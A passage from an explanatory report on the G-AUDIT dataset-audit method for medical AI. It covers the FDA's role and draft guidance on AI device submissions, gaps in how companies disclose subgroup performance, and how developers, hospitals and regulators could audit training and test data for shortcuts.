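| Method | What it needs | When to use it | What it can find | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-AUDIT | Data, labels, recorded attributes | Before or after training | Attributes a model could use as shortcuts | Unrecorded attributes |
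| AEquity | A small balanced sample, patient groups, a network | During data collection | Groups that need more data; unsuitable labels | Shortcuts that make no group harder to learn |
| Subgroup testing | A model's predictions, known groups | After training | Unequal performance | Groups nobody thought to test |
| AFISP | A model's predictions, a list of features | After training | Combinations of features linked to poor performance | Shortcuts that work throughout the test data |
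| Medical algorithmic audit | A model, its errors, clinical experts | Before and during clinical use | Unexpected errors and their consequences | Patterns too faint for people to see |
| Heat maps | Images, usually the model's internals | After training | Visible shortcuts in one part of an image | Features spread across the image |
| Error clustering (GEORGE, Domino) | A model's internal features and errors | After training | Unlabeled groups with many errors | The reason a cluster fails |

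## What the FDA's involvement means for developers and hospitals

FDA scientists helped develop G-AUDIT, but there is no sign that the agency has approved it or requires anyone to use it. A company choosing an audit method can't conclude from their involvement alone that the FDA favors this one.

### What the FDA contributed

The June 2025 preprint lists eight authors, three of them affiliated with the FDA's Center for Devices and Radiological Health. The March version listed one of those three, Adarsh Subbaswamy, under Johns Hopkins.

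The FDA also gave Mitchell Pavlak, one of the two lead authors, a research placement at the same center. Drenkow and colleagues say the placement paid for part of his work. The Oak Ridge Institute for Science and Education runs the placement program under an agreement between the FDA and the US Department of Energy.

Johns Hopkins kept control of the clinical notes and the FDA had no access to them, so the FDA co-authors must have worked from the results of the audit of those notes.

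### Authorship, listing and qualification

The preprint's acknowledgments call it a contribution of the FDA only in a statement that it is not subject to copyright. They also include a disclaimer that naming a commercial product does not imply endorsement by the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department. Neither statement evaluates G-AUDIT.

G-AUDIT was not among the 99 entries in the FDA's *Regulatory Science Tools Catalog* on November 18, 2026. Its absence means little, because the catalog collects tools from the FDA device center's own laboratories and G-AUDIT was developed mainly at Johns Hopkins. A listing would not amount to approval anyway, since the FDA warns companies that it has not evaluated whether the listed tools suit any specific use.

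The catalog does include three tools for related problems. The FDA describes bias.myti.report as a way to amplify a model's bias so researchers can test corrections at different levels of bias. DRAGen identifies the kinds of errors an image classifier might make on new populations. DomID clusters medical images to find unlabeled subgroups, which an auditor could then record as attributes and score.

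The FDA can formally approve a tool by qualifying it as a Medical Device Development Tool. The applicant proposes a context of use and performance criteria, then submits evidence that the tool meets them. According to the FDA, a qualified tool can be relied on in regulatory decisions when used in that context. An application for G-AUDIT might cover diagnoses with two possible outcomes made from skin photographs, and report how often the method finds planted artifacts of a given strength. The 2023 experiments with planted artifacts would provide initial evidence. Drenkow and colleagues do not mention applying.

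### What the FDA asks developers to report

The FDA gives its most detailed advice on data in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a draft guidance issued on January 7, 2025. It covers what a company should include when it asks to market a device that uses AI. According to FDA Law Blog's *AI May Make Your Device More Efficient* (2025), the agency had previously said little on the subject, and long requests for additional information had surprised companies during review.

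The guidance was still a draft in October 2026. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* included the final version only on its B-list, for documents the agency would publish if it had the resources. On October 2, Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finishing it had become a top priority for fiscal 2027, which ends in September 2027.

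Even the final guidance will not be legally binding. The FDA says that "should" means a recommendation, and that a company can take another approach if it satisfies the law. But a company that ignores the advice risks having reviewers ask for more information before they decide.

In the draft, the FDA warns of the problem that G-AUDIT addresses, which is that a model can learn features unique to a scanner, a clinical site or a group of patients that have little to do with disease. One of its examples is a dataset in which every diseased case was photographed with the same instrument, or every one included a ruler. It adds that such a flaw is particularly hard to find when the test data share it.

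The FDA recommends describing the training and test data and explaining any differences between them. The next table lists the agency's main recommendations and what an audit could add. "Labeling" here means the instructions and other information supplied with a device, not the diagnoses in a dataset.

| Part of the submission | What the FDA recommends reporting | What an audit could add |
|---|---|---|
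| Data collection | Clinical sites, dates, dataset size and limitations | How much the site or year reveals about the diagnosis |
| Representativeness | Disease severity, patient demographics, equipment and imaging protocols | Which of these attributes a model could detect and use |
| Test data | Separation from the training data, and why they give a robust external test | Whether both datasets contain the same shortcut |
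| Performance | Results by patient characteristics, site and equipment | Further subgroups to test |
| Risk management | Risks and how the company controls them | Scores for flagged attributes, before and after a correction |
| Labeling | Data sources, demographics, performance and known limitations | Shortcuts the company could not remove |

The FDA also asks how the company established the correct diagnosis for each case. If clinicians judged the cases, the company should report their qualifications, what information they saw and how much they disagreed. A company that keeps these records for each case can include the annotator as an attribute in the audit, which is rarely possible with public research datasets.

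A company can follow all this advice when describing a dataset without revealing a shortcut. It might list two clinics, two cameras and the overall cancer rate, but not mention that most of the cancer images came from one camera.

Testing at new sites, which the FDA generally recommends, can miss the shortcut too. Suppose a developer trains a model on the two-clinic data, then tests it at another cancer clinic and another general practice that happen to match the original two in camera type and cancer rate. The test sites are independent, but a model that recognizes only the camera would score as well there as at the original clinics. An audit of the test data would show that the camera has the same utility as in the training data, so the developer would know that the test cannot expose this shortcut.

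The FDA recommends processing test data only in ways that match the device's real use. If the device will accept photographs with no recorded skin color, the company should keep such photographs in the test set. An auditor who drops them from the analysis should say how many.

The larger problem with using an audit as evidence is that the company chooses which attributes to audit. A developer who leaves out the camera can truthfully report that no attribute scored highly. To use the results, a reviewer would also need the full list of attributes, the share of missing values for each, the bins and the type of surrogate model. Developers can use the FDA's Q-Submission Program to ask what evidence it would accept before they file. The FDA says such early contact could be especially helpful when a company uses new methods to validate a device.

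### What companies disclose now

Published studies of commercial products often don't report results by patient group. Osaka Metropolitan University's *Check for copycat bias in medical AI* describes a June 2026 review, led by Shannon Walston, of 545 studies validating 252 commercial radiology products. Only 77 of the studies (14%), covering 52 products (21%), included both demographic details and results by subgroup. Studies had not become more likely to report performance by subgroup over time.

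Even when studies report subgroups, the groups may be too small. In studies of AI for detecting tuberculosis, the reviewers judged that 67% of the reported datasets risked having too few patients to compare the sexes reliably. With so few patients, a real gap in performance between women and men could easily go unnoticed.

The review covers published studies, and companies may have given regulators unpublished results. But a hospital choosing a product usually has only the public information.

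Evidence that devices help patients is even scarcer. Lunde (2026) searched a trial registry and the medical literature for studies of all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had cleared or approved by December 5, 2025.

| | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared or approved | 1,357 | 100% |
| Linked to a registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Trial results posted | 12 | 0.9% |
| Peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
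| Evaluated on patient-centered outcomes | 3 | 0.2% |

Patient-centered outcomes include deaths, illness and hospital readmissions. Most of the studies Lunde found (62%) were observational, with small groups of similar patients and few subgroup analyses. Lunde blames financial incentives, the difficulty of running trials at several hospitals, and regulatory pathways that let a company compare a new device with one already on the market.

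The other 1,323 devices may still have been tested, since a company can test a model on stored images without registering a prospective trial, and the searches may have missed some trials. Deaths and readmissions are also a poor measure of some products, such as software that only sharpens a scan. But for a device meant to change treatment, good accuracy on stored images does not show that patients do better.

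A dataset audit would not fill that gap. A model trained on data with no detectable shortcut could still fail to help patients, for example because doctors ignore its warnings or because earlier diagnosis does not change the treatment. An audit also would not supply the missing subgroup results, because it measures risk in the data, not a model's errors. It would add information about equipment, sites and record-keeping that a table of patients' ages and sexes leaves out.

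### Who can run an audit

ICT&health reports that the researchers hope developers, health-care organizations and regulators will use the method, but these groups have very different access to data.

The developer is in the best position to audit a dataset, because it holds the images, the diagnoses and whatever attributes the hospitals recorded. A company that buys data should ask for the site, equipment and imaging protocol in the contract, since they may be impossible to recover later. It should also audit the data before finishing the model, while it can still collect more images.

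A company that builds on another firm's general-purpose model may not hold the original training data, in which case it can audit only the data it adds and the data it uses for testing. G-AUDIT also needs a defined label, which is harder to supply for a device that writes free-text answers. The rules for such devices are at an earlier stage. In an August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to assess the risks of generative AI devices, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. Taylor reports that the agency also plans to draft guidance on generative AI in fiscal 2027.

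A hospital buying a product usually cannot audit the training data, but it can ask the seller for audit results and a list of the attributes the audit covered. It can also ask whether the test sites used the same equipment as the training sites, and how the model performed on each type of scanner. If the seller never recorded which scanner was used for each image, nobody has checked whether the model uses scanner type as a shortcut.

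The hospital can also audit the data it uses to test the product. Suppose it tests a pneumonia detector on 1,000 of its own chest X-rays. Staff took 300 with a portable machine, mostly at the bedsides of very ill patients, and half of these show pneumonia. The other 700 came from a fixed machine, and 10% of them show pneumonia. A model that recognized only the type of machine would have an AUC of 0.74, so a respectable overall score would be weak evidence that the detector recognizes pneumonia. The utility of the machine type is about 0.13 bits, which staff can calculate in a spreadsheet without training a model. The hospital should then measure the detector's AUC separately for each machine. This would show whether the overall score overstated the detector's performance, but not which shortcuts exist in the seller's training data.

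A hospital that builds its own model has the data and can run the full audit. How the law should treat such models is under debate. According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb wants Congress to create separate rules for models that academic medical centers develop and use themselves. He opposes both regulating them as commercial devices and leaving them unregulated.

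A regulator may see only the company's summary of its data, but that is enough to check part of an audit because mutual information depends only on counts. In the two-clinic example, a reviewer who knows how many malignant and benign images each clinic supplied can recalculate the clinic's utility without seeing the images. If the company also supplied a table of actual and predicted clinics for each diagnosis, the reviewer could recalculate detectability, but could not tell whether a better surrogate would have predicted the clinic more accurately. To check this, the reviewer could ask the company to add a faint artifact to the images and report whether the surrogate detected it.
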